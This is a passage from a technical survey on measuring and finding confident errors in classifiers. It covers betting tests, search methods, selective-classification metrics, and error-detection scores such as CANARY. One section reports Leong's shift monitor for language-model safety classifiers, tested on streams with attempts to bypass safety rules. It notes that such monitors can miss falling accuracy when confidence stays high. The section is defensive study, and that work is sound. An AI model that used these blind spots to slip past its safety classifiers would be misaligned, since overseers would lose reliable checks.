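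The betting test has this problem too. Henzi and colleagues show that their bet stays valid for dependent data, but it then tests the hypothesis that each prediction is wrong with probability 1 − c given all the earlier labels. The video classifier violates this hypothesis even if it is calibrated overall, because after one wrong frame the next is almost certainly wrong too. A single wrong clip would multiply the stake by 3⁵, or 243, so the sceptic should bet once per clip instead.

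Loan defaults also occur together, since a recession affects many borrowers at once. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* notes that the binomial, Hosmer–Lemeshow and Spiegelhalter tests all assume independent defaults. It proposes a test that uses the average default rate over several periods and allows defaults within a period to be related. But the sample size is then the number of periods, which may be small even if a bank has millions of loans. Xu's monitor allows the overall level to change from month to month but still assumes that loans within a month are independent given that level.

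### What monitors detect without labels

When labels are late or missing, an operator can still monitor the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) does this for four classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models. The monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of the stream by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). Leong set the alarm level from 50 streams of harmless prompts.

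Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known attempts to bypass safety rules. In 86.8 percent of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change but not on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2 to 9.5 percent, depending on the classifier. These rates rose 5.4-fold on a more varied mix of harmless prompts, unless Leong recalibrated the alarm level for that mix.

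These alarms show that the scores changed, not that the classifiers made more errors. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so a classifier that recognized every one of them would also have triggered an alarm. Leong states that the experiment does not measure how well the alarms detect falling accuracy.

Errors can also increase without any change in the confidence scores. If a company changes its rules about which prompts count as harmful, the same prompts will still get the same scores, but more of the classifier's answers will be wrong. Leong cites a case where a small drift in a safety classifier's internal representations destroyed its accuracy while its confidence stayed high.

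The operator could estimate the error rate without labels by averaging 1 − c, but this works only if the classifier is still calibrated, which is in doubt. In the earlier tests on satellite images with artificial cloud, confidence fell far less than accuracy, so this estimate would have been much too low.

A change in the scores is still a good reason to collect labels. The operator can label a random sample of the predictions made after the alarm and start a new bet with a stake of 1. The 5 percent guarantee applies to this bet because the scores, not the new labels, determined when it began.

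## Searching for confident errors with few labels

Random sampling finds confident errors slowly. If the classifier is calibrated, labeling 100 random inputs with a confidence of 0.99 reveals about one error. A search uses other information about the inputs to choose which ones people label, so it can find errors at well above the predicted rate even if the classifier is calibrated.

### Why a search can succeed on a calibrated classifier

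Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.9, half on outdoor photographs and half on indoor ones. All 500 outdoor predictions are right, but only 80 percent of the indoor ones are. The classifier is calibrated because it makes 100 errors in total, as its confidence implies. Labeling 50 predictions chosen at random would uncover about 5 errors, while labeling 50 indoor predictions would uncover about 10. The standardized discovery ratio (SDR) is the number of errors found divided by the number predicted, so for the indoor sample it is about 10/5, or 2.

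Recalibration cannot repair this if it uses only the confidence score, because it gives the same new score to both groups. The remaining problem is the grouping loss, the subject of *Beyond calibration* (2022). If errors are scored by squared difference, as in the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probability of being right among predictions with the same confidence. In the example it is

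[(1.0 − 0.9)² + (0.8 − 0.9)²] / 2 = 0.01

The paper constructs accurate, calibrated classifiers with a high grouping loss, including a realistic case based on a neural network's output.

An evaluator can't observe the true probability for a single input, but can compare accuracy across groups of inputs. The variance in accuracy between groups is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because a finer split might reveal more variance. For instance, if the indoor errors all came from photographs taken at night, splitting by light as well would raise the estimate.

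*Beyond calibration* proves, however, that the simple estimate is too high on average when there are few labels. If 100 predictions each have exactly a 90 percent chance of being right, their grouping loss is zero. But splitting them into ten groups of ten gives an average estimate of 0.0081, almost as much as the real loss of 0.01 in the example. The paper derives a correction for the Brier score. Anyone who labels ten inputs from each of many groups and reports the worst group faces the same problem, and should confirm the weakness with new labels from that group.

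An SDR above 1 on searched data is therefore evidence of a local weakness, but we can infer little from it about overall calibration, as the cats and dogs example from Bennette and colleagues showed earlier.

The betting test from the previous section can check such a result if the evaluator changes the hypothesis to say that every prediction is wrong with probability 1 − c, regardless of its other features and the earlier labels. If that is true, no search that chooses each input before seeing its label can, on average, find more errors than predicted. A stake that reaches 20 is then good evidence that confidence is too high on some inputs, though it does not identify them.

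### Paying people to find errors

The "beat the machine" scheme of Attenberg and colleagues pays people bonuses for finding web pages that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence, so the budget is measured in money instead of labels. According to Maurer and Bennette, the reward formula came from trial and error and also favoured variety in the pages. Many of the errors were systematic, concentrated in particular regions of the classifier's inputs, and the later algorithms rely on this finding.

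People can find kinds of error that no existing dataset contains. But since they choose the pages, the number of errors they find doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a more guided version, which Vandenhof and Law call "Contradict the Machine". An algorithm learns simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, such as "a review containing 'excellent' is positive". Workers then see a rule and try to write an example that breaks it, such as a negative review that calls only the popcorn excellent. A second algorithm chooses the rules most likely to lead to errors. On three datasets, this method found confident errors more efficiently than the best earlier methods.

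*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded participants for finding misclassified images in an existing collection, Open Images. This avoided the need to produce photographs to order, which is harder than writing sentences.

### A bandit over groups of similar inputs

The algorithmic searches treat the classifier as a black box. They start from a pool of unlabelled inputs that the classifier has assigned to one critical class with confidence above 0.65. Each search picks an input, a person labels it, and this repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

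| Search | Data | Classifiers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | Two sets of film sentences, Amazon reviews, cats and dogs | Mainly decision trees | 20% of the pool |
| Coverage (Bansal and Weld) | The same four | Logistic regression for text, a convolutional network for images | 50 in the plotted run on cats and dogs |
| Facility locations (Maurer and Bennette) | The same four | Logistic regression for text, a convolutional network for images | 100 from samples of 1,000 |
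| Adversarial distance (Bennette and colleagues) | Cats and dogs, faces, footwear | Convolutional networks | 50 from samples of 2,000 |

In most cases the researchers created the weakness on purpose. They removed certain sentences or animals from the training data, trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, or trained for too long. These tests measure how well a search finds planted, systematic errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

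Lakkaraju and colleagues begin by dividing the pool into groups with short descriptions, such as "contains these words and not that one". A good description covers inputs that are similar to each other in features and confidence and different from those in other groups. The algorithm gives better descriptions lower weights, then repeatedly adds the description that covers the most remaining inputs per unit of weight.

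The search then treats each group as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the payout is one point per error, less the labelling cost. After labelling one input from every group, the search always draws next from the group with the highest value of

average points so far + √[2 ln(total labels) / labels in this group]

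The second term is large for groups with few labels, so the search keeps returning to them. The search also uses up the errors in a group, so it gives less weight to older results in both terms. A result's weight is the number of inputs left in the group now divided by the number left when the result came in. If 15 inputs remained then and 10 remain now, the result has a weight of two-thirds.

For the classifier trained on black dogs and lighter cats, one group contained mostly white chihuahuas, another mostly white cats, and a third mostly brown dogs. The search rarely sampled the white cats, which resembled the training data and produced few errors. It sampled the brown dogs often, and the chihuahuas too until none were left.

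On all four datasets, the search came closer to an ideal policy's score than random sampling, labelling the least confident predictions first, or picking the inputs least like the training data. But the labelling budget was generous, at 200 labels for every 1,000 confident predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues say the method depends on two assumptions: confident errors occur in clusters, and the available features can separate those clusters. Without such features, they say, no search could beat random sampling.

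### Rewarding variety

A bandit that earns a point per error has no reason to leave a group that keeps producing them. On the cats and dogs, its first five finds in a test by Bansal and Weld were photographs of three similar-looking cats. They therefore proposed a score that depends on how well the errors cover the whole pool:

U = sum over all predictions x of c(x) × similarity of x to the nearest error found

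Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero with distance. A second error right next to the first adds almost nothing to the score, whereas an error in an unexplored area with many confident predictions adds a lot.

Finding the best set of inputs is intractable, so the algorithm works greedily. For each input, it multiplies the estimated probability of an error by the coverage that an error there would add, and it requests a label for the input with the highest product. The error probability comes from the input's cluster:

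(λ × initial estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels spent in the cluster)

With λ = 5, an initial estimate of 0.1 and 3 errors in 5 labels, the new estimate is 3.5/10, or 0.35. The constant λ determines how quickly the labels override the initial estimate.

The greedy search scored 24 to 46 percent higher than the bandit, depending on the dataset. This is not surprising, because the bandit was designed for a different goal. On average, the greedy search scored 60.9 percent as high as one given the locations of all the errors in advance.

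More seriously, Maurer and Bennette found that simply labelling the least confident predictions typically earned a higher coverage score than the coverage search did, across 1,000 random samples from each dataset with 100 labels per search. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. Whichever result is more typical, the formula has a clear weakness. It uses the confidence c(x) of the predictions near an error, not the error's own confidence, so many errors at a confidence of 0.66 can earn a high score if confident predictions surround them.

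### Rewarding overconfidence

Maurer and Bennette borrowed their alternative from the facility-locations problem, in which a company decides where to build depots so that each is worth its cost and customers live near one. The score is

W = sum over errors found of ln[1 / (1 − c)] − average distance from each prediction to the nearest error found

If the classifier is calibrated, finding one error at confidence c takes 1/(1 − c) labels on average, so the reward for finding it is the logarithm of that number, which is 1.0 at a confidence of 0.65 and 3.0 at 0.95. To estimate where errors are likely, the search fits a logistic regression to the confidence and features of the inputs labelled so far, and refits it after each new label.

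The reward still does not isolate overconfidence. For a calibrated classifier, the expected reward of one label at confidence c is (1 − c) ln[1/(1 − c)], which is 0.37 at c = 0.65 and only 0.15 at c = 0.95. If distance does not affect the choice, the search will select a calibrated prediction at 0.65 over a prediction at 0.95 until the estimated error rate at 0.95 exceeds about 12 percent, more than twice the 5 percent that its confidence implies.

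The results fit this. On the two sets of film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident at fairly low confidence levels, all the searches had similar SDRs, including the one that labelled the least confident predictions first. The facility-locations search typically did better on the Amazon reviews and the animals, where the classifiers were most overconfident at higher confidence levels. On the animals, its median SDR was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

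### Images whose class is easy to change

The search by Bennette and colleagues does not learn from labels at all. It ranks the whole pool before anyone labels an image:

1. For each image, an attack algorithm looks for a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier change its answer. It begins with a heavily altered image that already gets a different answer, then moves step by step towards the original while keeping the different answer.
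2. The size of the change is the average absolute difference per pixel.
3. A smooth curve fitted to all the images gives the typical size of change at each level of confidence.
4. The adversarial distance of an image is its own change minus the typical change at its confidence. People label the images with the lowest values first.

Without step 3, the search would mostly return low-confidence predictions, because these are generally easy to change. An image whose predicted class is unusually easy to change may contain evidence for another class that the confidence score does not reflect. In one example, a classifier classified a photograph of a dog as a cat, apparently because of a light-coloured hand. After a small change, the prediction became "dog", and an explanation tool then highlighted the dark nose.

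Bennette and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 random samples of each test set. The adversarial-distance search had the highest SDR on all three datasets. The bandit, the coverage search, random sampling and labelling the least confident predictions first all had SDRs near 1 on the animal and footwear datasets. Labelling the least confident predictions found more errors in total, but only because their confidence scores already predicted more errors. The adversarial-distance search found more errors than random sampling among predictions of about the same confidence, which is better evidence of a hidden weakness. The first errors it found in the animal dataset were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which exposed the planted bias.

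All five methods spread their 50 labels about equally widely, and none got stuck in one cluster here. However, the measure of spread used raw pixels, which may be a poor guide to whether two errors have the same cause.

The SDR of the adversarial-distance search fell as labelling continued, from about 4 after 20 labels on the animals to just over 2 after 50. Bennette and colleagues suggest using the first errors it finds to train a separate model to predict where the classifier fails. The search reduces the number of labels needed but requires more computation, since it must run an adversarial attack on every image in the pool.

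### How much FALCON-Discover adds

*FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) combines three kinds of signal to rank predictions for review. Certainty signals include confidence and entropy. Support signals measure how close an input is to the training data and whether its neighbours there have the same label. Stability signals measure how far the prediction moves when the input is mixed with a nearby training example. A logistic regression learns from labelled validation data which combinations of signals indicate an error at a confidence of 0.9 or more. A reviewer checks the top-ranked 20 percent of the test predictions.

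On Adult, a dataset for predicting income from census records, the test data contained 117 confident errors on average. The ranking placed 84 of them in the top 20 percent, while the best earlier method, chosen on validation data, placed 11. A random 20 percent would contain about 23, so the earlier method did worse than chance. Methods that rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong tend to put low-confidence predictions first, which by definition can't be confident errors.

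In an ablation, Cenacchi and colleagues removed groups of signals from the method, and the results undermine their explanation of the gain. The table gives the average share of confident errors in the top 20 percent for the three datasets with the best results.

| Signals used | Share of confident errors found |
|---|---|
| All | 0.723 |
| All except support | 0.761 |
| All except stability | 0.784 |
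| Certainty only | 0.797 |
| Support only | 0.332 |
| Stability only | 0.286 |

Removing support or stability improved the result, and certainty alone did best. Cenacchi and colleagues argue that certainty shows where confident errors begin, while the other signals help to locate and explain them. Their description of the regions provides little evidence for this. On Adult, predictions in the region with the most confident errors looked well supported and stable by the method's own measures, with an average support of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an average movement of only 0.008 when the inputs changed.

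A simpler explanation is that the ranking learned to pick predictions just above the threshold. A calibrated classifier with no hidden weakness might make 3,000 predictions with confidence below 0.9, 2,000 at 0.92 and 5,000 at 0.995. It would make 160 errors at 0.92 and 25 at 0.995. Reviewing the 2,000 predictions at 0.92 would then find 86 percent of the confident errors, with an SDR of exactly 1. A logistic regression can learn such a ranking from certainty signals alone, because confidence rises towards 1 while entropy falls, and a weighted sum of the two can peak in between. Cenacchi and colleagues do not compare the number of errors found with the number expected from the scores, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

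The method also did worse on Phoneme, where it found 33 percent of the confident errors and the best earlier method found 51 percent, though there were too few such errors for a firm comparison. It was slightly behind on Spambase. On Magic Telescope it found 22 percent, hardly better than chance, but in other tables in the paper the same ranking found 24 and 35 percent on that dataset.

All seven datasets are tabular with two classes, and the robustness checks used ensembles of decision trees. The results are therefore weak evidence about deep classifiers of images or text. Cenacchi and colleagues say that support and stability would need new definitions for those classifiers. The method also needs a validation set with enough labelled confident errors to learn from, which an evaluator with few labels lacks.

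### Retraining on the errors found

Correcting the errors found and retraining on them helps most when a whole class was missing from the training data. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini trained a classifier on photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on those classes plus airplanes, giraffes and clocks. In each round, they selected 100 images whose confident predictions were likely to be wrong, added them to the training set with labels taken from people's descriptions, and retrained the classifier.

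To choose the images, the search listed the 100 test images most similar to each candidate, first by the network's features and then by the nouns in captions that five people had written. Little overlap between the two lists suggested that the network represented the image differently from how people described it. This method takes far more human effort than providing 100 labels per round, because every test image also needs captions. Han and colleagues took their captions from an existing dataset.

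When the search added only images from the three missing classes, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round. An evaluator would not normally know which classes are missing, and without that knowledge accuracy took ten rounds to reach 0.82. The remaining errors also became less confident. In the first round, wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.785 on the missing classes and 0.678 on the known ones. This difference disappeared after more rounds, which made the errors easier to catch by their confidence scores.

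Han and colleagues' search found more confident errors than Bansal and Weld's coverage search, but with up to 500 added images, the coverage search led to better predictions on the missing classes. Its images were spread more evenly over those classes, which supports Bansal and Weld's argument for variety.

The gains are much smaller when no class is missing. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) retrained the language models BERT and Llama 2 as classifiers for three text tasks. They counted errors made with a confidence of at least 0.65 on test texts in which an attack algorithm had changed words or characters. Retraining on relabelled errors reduced the count by 11.1 percent for BERT and 7.1 percent for Llama 2. For BERT, over 60 percent of the reduction came from one of the six combinations of task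 and attack, and the total count for the other five fell by less than 6 percent.

New examples written to target the weakness worked better. Crowd workers or GPT-3.5 looked at an error, proposed a reason for it and wrote new texts that fit that reason. They also proposed other ways the classifier might fail and wrote texts for those. Adding these texts, equal to about 2 percent of the training set, cut the number of confident errors by 22.4 percent on average when GPT-3.5 wrote them and by 15.8 percent when people did. The human study cost $1,072 and the GPT-3.5 version cost $46.

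People did better on a task close to everyday language, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one case, they removed 56 percent of BERT's confident errors. On a less familiar task, judging whether a sentence answers a question, some people misunderstood the instructions. In one case, their texts increased the number of BERT's confident errors by 5 percent.

After retraining, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original in most cases. But Lippmann and colleagues measured accuracy on the unaltered texts and counted confident errors on the altered ones, so some of the reduction in confident errors may come from lower confidence in answers that are still wrong. Their plots for one task show that confidence in wrong answers fell after retraining.

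## Flagging confident errors before the label is known

Tests and searches both need labels, but people who use a classifier often have to decide whether to act on a prediction before any label arrives. They usually act on predictions with high scores and send the rest for human review. How well this works depends on separability, which is how well the score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and even a calibrated score can rank them poorly.

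### Two calibrated classifiers

Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 items and each gets 900 right. Classifier A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Classifier B gives 0.99 to 800 answers, 8 of them wrong, and 0.54 to the other 200, 92 of them wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 0.01 × 800 = 8 and 0.46 × 200 = 92.

If there is time to check 200 answers, B's users can check the ones with confidence 0.54 and catch 92 of the 100 errors. A's users can only check 200 at random and catch about 20. With a threshold of 0.9, A makes 100 high-confidence errors and B makes 8.

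Selective classification accepts only the predictions whose score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold becomes more lenient. The table gives some points on the curves, with ties between scores broken at random.

| Coverage | Risk for A | Risk for B | Risk for a perfect ranking |
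|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.100 for A and 0.020 for B. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.005 here, because any coverage above 90 percent includes some errors. Subtracting this minimum gives the excess AURC, 0.095 for A and 0.014 for B, which compares classifiers of different accuracy more fairly.

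The other common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Every pair ties for A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For B, 88 percent of the right answers and 8 percent of the wrong ones are at 0.99, which gives

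- right answer higher: 0.88 × 0.92 ≈ 0.81
- tie: 0.88 × 0.08 + 0.12 × 0.92 ≈ 0.18

B's AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

### What recalibration does to the ranking

Recalibrating A cannot help its users, because any function of a constant score is also constant. More generally, a recalibration that replaces each score c with g(c) leaves separability unchanged if g is strictly increasing.

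1. For any two predictions, g(c₁) > g(c₂) exactly when c₁ > c₂, and the new scores tie exactly when the old ones did.
2. The AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it does not change.
3. A threshold of g(t) on the new scores accepts the same predictions as a threshold of t on the old ones. The risk–coverage curve does not change either.

The function has to be strictly increasing, because any flat stretch turns different scores into ties. If all of B's predictions went into one bin and their scores were replaced with the bin's accuracy, each would have a confidence of 0.9. B would still be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.5. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against recalibration by binning for this reason.

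Temperature scaling is a less clear case. It keeps the order of the logits for each input, but it can change the order of the confidence scores across inputs. With temperature T, the confidence is

1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of e^(−gap/T))

where each gap is the top logit minus the logit of the other class. With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap means a higher confidence at any temperature, so the ranking stays the same. With more classes, the ranking can change.

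*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. One image has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, so its confidence is higher than that of another image with 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 changes their confidence scores to 0.59 and 0.77, which reverses the order. This happens because the second image's three other classes each drop from 0.20 to about 0.08, while the first image's second most likely class stays at about 0.40.

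Such changes are usually slight at ordinary temperatures but can be larger at extreme ones. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 15 lowered the average AUROC of ten networks from 0.841 to 0.789. The temperatures fitted to CIFAR-10H in an earlier section were between 2 and 3.2. Most of the fall came between temperatures of 1 and 10, after which the AUROC levelled off. The formula predicts this, because at very high temperatures the ranking depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit.

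### Confidence as a baseline

The simplest score for flagging errors is the confidence itself. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech. The table gives four of their results.

| Data | Error rate | Average confidence of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
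| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The confidence was misleading as a probability. The wrong answers on MNIST had an average confidence of 0.86, and the same classifier gave images of random noise an average confidence of 0.91. But the right answers usually had even higher confidence, so ranking by confidence worked well. These classifiers are roughly the reverse of classifier A, whose scores are accurate probabilities but useless for ranking.

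Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, tried to improve on this baseline. They point out that the confidence is by definition the largest probability, so it tends to be high even for errors. They would rather use the true-class probability, the quantity whose negative logarithm is surprisal. With K classes, it has two useful properties:

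- If it is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher probability.
- If it is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong, because at least one other class must have more than 1/K.

Between these two bounds, a prediction can be right or wrong. With three classes, a prediction with a true-class probability of 0.4 is right if the other two classes have 0.3 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Corbière and colleagues found that very few predictions overlapped in this range in practice.

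The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to it. ConfidNet takes the trained classifier's internal features as input and learns from the training examples, whose labels are known. This leaves the classifier and its predictions unchanged.

ConfidNet can improve the ranking only if those features contain information that the confidence does not. Suppose its only input were the confidence c of a calibrated two-class classifier. The classifier would assign the true class probability c in a fraction c of cases and 1 − c in the rest, so the best estimate of that probability would be c² + (1 − c)². This estimate increases with c from 0.5 upwards, so it would give the same ranking as the confidence.

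The features helped only slightly. ConfidNet raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. Averaging one network's outputs over repeated runs, with some of its units randomly switched off in each, did almost as well, at 0.921 and 0.861.

An accurate classifier makes few errors for an error detector to learn from. Training ConfidNet on held-out data instead of the training set made it worse on five of the six tasks, probably because the held-out sets were small. The exception was CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96 percent of the training images but only 66 percent of the held-out ones.

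### When calibration makes errors harder to find

A method that improves calibration can make the ranking worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained image classifiers with several methods for reducing overconfidence. Label smoothing sets the training target for the true class slightly below 1. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. The table gives the AUROC for a 110-layer ResNet.

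| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.908 | 0.850 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.842 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.829 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.14 to 2.97 percent, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60 percent, but neither improved the AUROC. Temperature scaling with a temperature fitted on validation data made the ranking slightly worse, and even the best temperature for the test data gave a negligible gain.

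Zhu and colleagues explain the damage by looking at right and wrong answers separately. Label smoothing and mixup lower the confidence of all predictions, including the right ones. That brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also makes the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap more. The ECE does not capture this overlap, because it is zero whenever the accuracy at each confidence level equals that confidence, as with classifier A.

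The choice of measure matters because AURC can improve as a network becomes more accurate, even if the network ranks its errors less well. On CIFAR-100, for example, mixup lowered a wide ResNet's AURC from 0.0520 to 0.0505 but raised its excess AURC from 0.0302 to 0.0320.

The two properties can improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two methods that look for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. One averages the weights from different points in training, and the other trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights shift slightly. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the ResNet's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut its ECE from 4.14 to 0.50 percent.

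Researchers still dispute the effect of temperature scaling. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a 2023 study by Galil and colleagues found that it can improve selective classification. Both sides report small changes at ordinary temperatures, which makes the disagreement less serious.

### Better probabilities with almost no skill

Recalibration can also make an uninformative score look much better. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied four open language models that write programs. They counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, and measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the program's tokens (pieces of text).

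One of the models, CodeLlama, passed the tests on 46.0 percent of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a collection of introductory programming problems. Its average confidence was 0.925 for programs that passed and 0.919 for programs that failed. Confidence was therefore about twice as high as accuracy and hardly distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones.

Rathnasuriya and Yang recalibrated these scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability. The Brier score, or average squared error, fell from 0.459 to 0.248. That looks like a large improvement, but a forecaster who gave every program a 46 percent chance would do equally well, with a Brier score of

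0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.248

The Brier skill score measures the improvement over this constant forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

It was −0.85 before recalibration and about 0.001 afterwards. Platt scaling removed the overconfidence and made the model similar to classifier A.

Confidence can still rank outputs somewhat usefully when the skill score is near zero. Among the 10 percent of CodeLlama's programs with the highest confidence, 66 percent passed, compared with 46 percent overall. However, that group contains only 38 programs, and the other models and tasks showed no consistent pattern. For OpenCoder, the most confident 10 percent passed about as often as the whole set.

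On BigCodeBench, a harder collection of 1,140 tasks, selecting by confidence was worse than selecting at random. CodeLlama passed 6.5 percent of the tasks overall, but none of its most confident 10 percent of programs passed. Failed programs had a higher average confidence (0.956) than successful ones (0.943). Recalibrating the confidence scores with an increasing function can't fix this, because it keeps the programs in the same order.

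Other signals did not solve the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 measures on MBPP+ and another small benchmark, including entropy, disagreement between several generated programs, and a language model's own judgement of the code. None had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model, and the best measure varied by setting. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

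### Whether other signals add anything

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* cites a large 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, which found that confidence is surprisingly hard to beat for image classifiers. In its own experiments on CIFAR-100, averaging five separately trained networks improved ranking the most. Such ensembles can also estimate epistemic uncertainty, but they multiply the compute needed for training and use.

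One approach is to check whether the predicted class stays the same when the input changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation, blur or added noise. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same with how much the confidence changes on average. In 201 evaluations on clean images, the score was worse on average than plain confidence at ranking errors for every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

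Kalita and Singh offer an explanation. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest logits. A change to the image can flip the answer only if the top logit's fall plus a rival's rise is at least as large as the margin. This sum is at most √2 times the displacement, the overall size of the change in the logits, so

flip → margin ≤ √2 × displacement

The original output already contains the margin, so the extra computation can add information only if, among images with the same margin, the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones. Among such images, the displacement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

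This seems to conflict with the adversarial-distance search of Bennette and colleagues, which found more errors among images where the classifier's answer was unusually easy to flip given its confidence. But the two studies measured different things. Bennette and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each image that would flip the answer, and they tested classifiers with planted weaknesses or shifted data. Kalita and Singh also found that consistency helped when they added noise to the images, but not under other kinds of shift.

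Another approach measures how typical an input's features are. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each image's features to the average for its predicted class. A logistic regression then combined this distance with confidence and entropy.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 |
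| Distance | 0.822 |
| All three | 0.881 |

Adding the distance made the ranking worse. The regression could have given it no weight, but logistic regression is fitted to predict probabilities rather than to rank, and it had only 76 errors to learn from. The result comes from a single training run on one dataset of clean images, but it resembles the ablation of FALCON-Discover, where certainty signals alone did best.

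### How CANARY combines features with confidence

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that most feature distances fail because they measure information the confidence already contains. Training separates the classes in a network's features, and the last layer computes the logits from these differences. A distance in the full feature space therefore mostly measures the same differences.

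Their method, CANARY, looks at what is left over. It needs no further training of the classifier and works as follows.

1. Take the features just before the last layer. For the image network ViT-B/16, these are 768 numbers per image.
2. Using correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which the features vary most, by principal component analysis. Remove these directions. The remainder is the residual.
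3. Store the residuals of the correctly classified training images, grouped by class.
4. For a new image, compare its residual with those stored for the predicted class, and measure the distance to the 100th nearest. A large distance means that the image is unusual for its predicted class.
5. Turn the distance into a typicality score between 0 and 1, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Turn the confidence into a percentile on the same images.
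6. Combine the two:

   score = w × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality)

The weight w is the value that gives the best AUROC on clean validation images. Suppose w is 0.9 and an image has a confidence percentile of 0.5. If its typicality is 0.5, its score is −0.69. If its typicality is 0.01, its score is −1.08, the same as for an image with a typicality of 0.5 and a confidence percentile of 0.32. An unusual residual therefore lowers an image's rank noticeably but does not override the confidence.

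Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet-trained networks on 77 shifts each: 15 types of artificial corruption at five levels of severity, plus two collections of difficult or stylized pictures. CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions by excess AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss was 0.0002 in AUROC.

| Network | AUROC: confidence | AUROC: CANARY | Excess AURC: confidence | Excess AURC: CANARY |
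|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0582 | 0.0578 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0614 | 0.0569 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0875 | 0.0780 |

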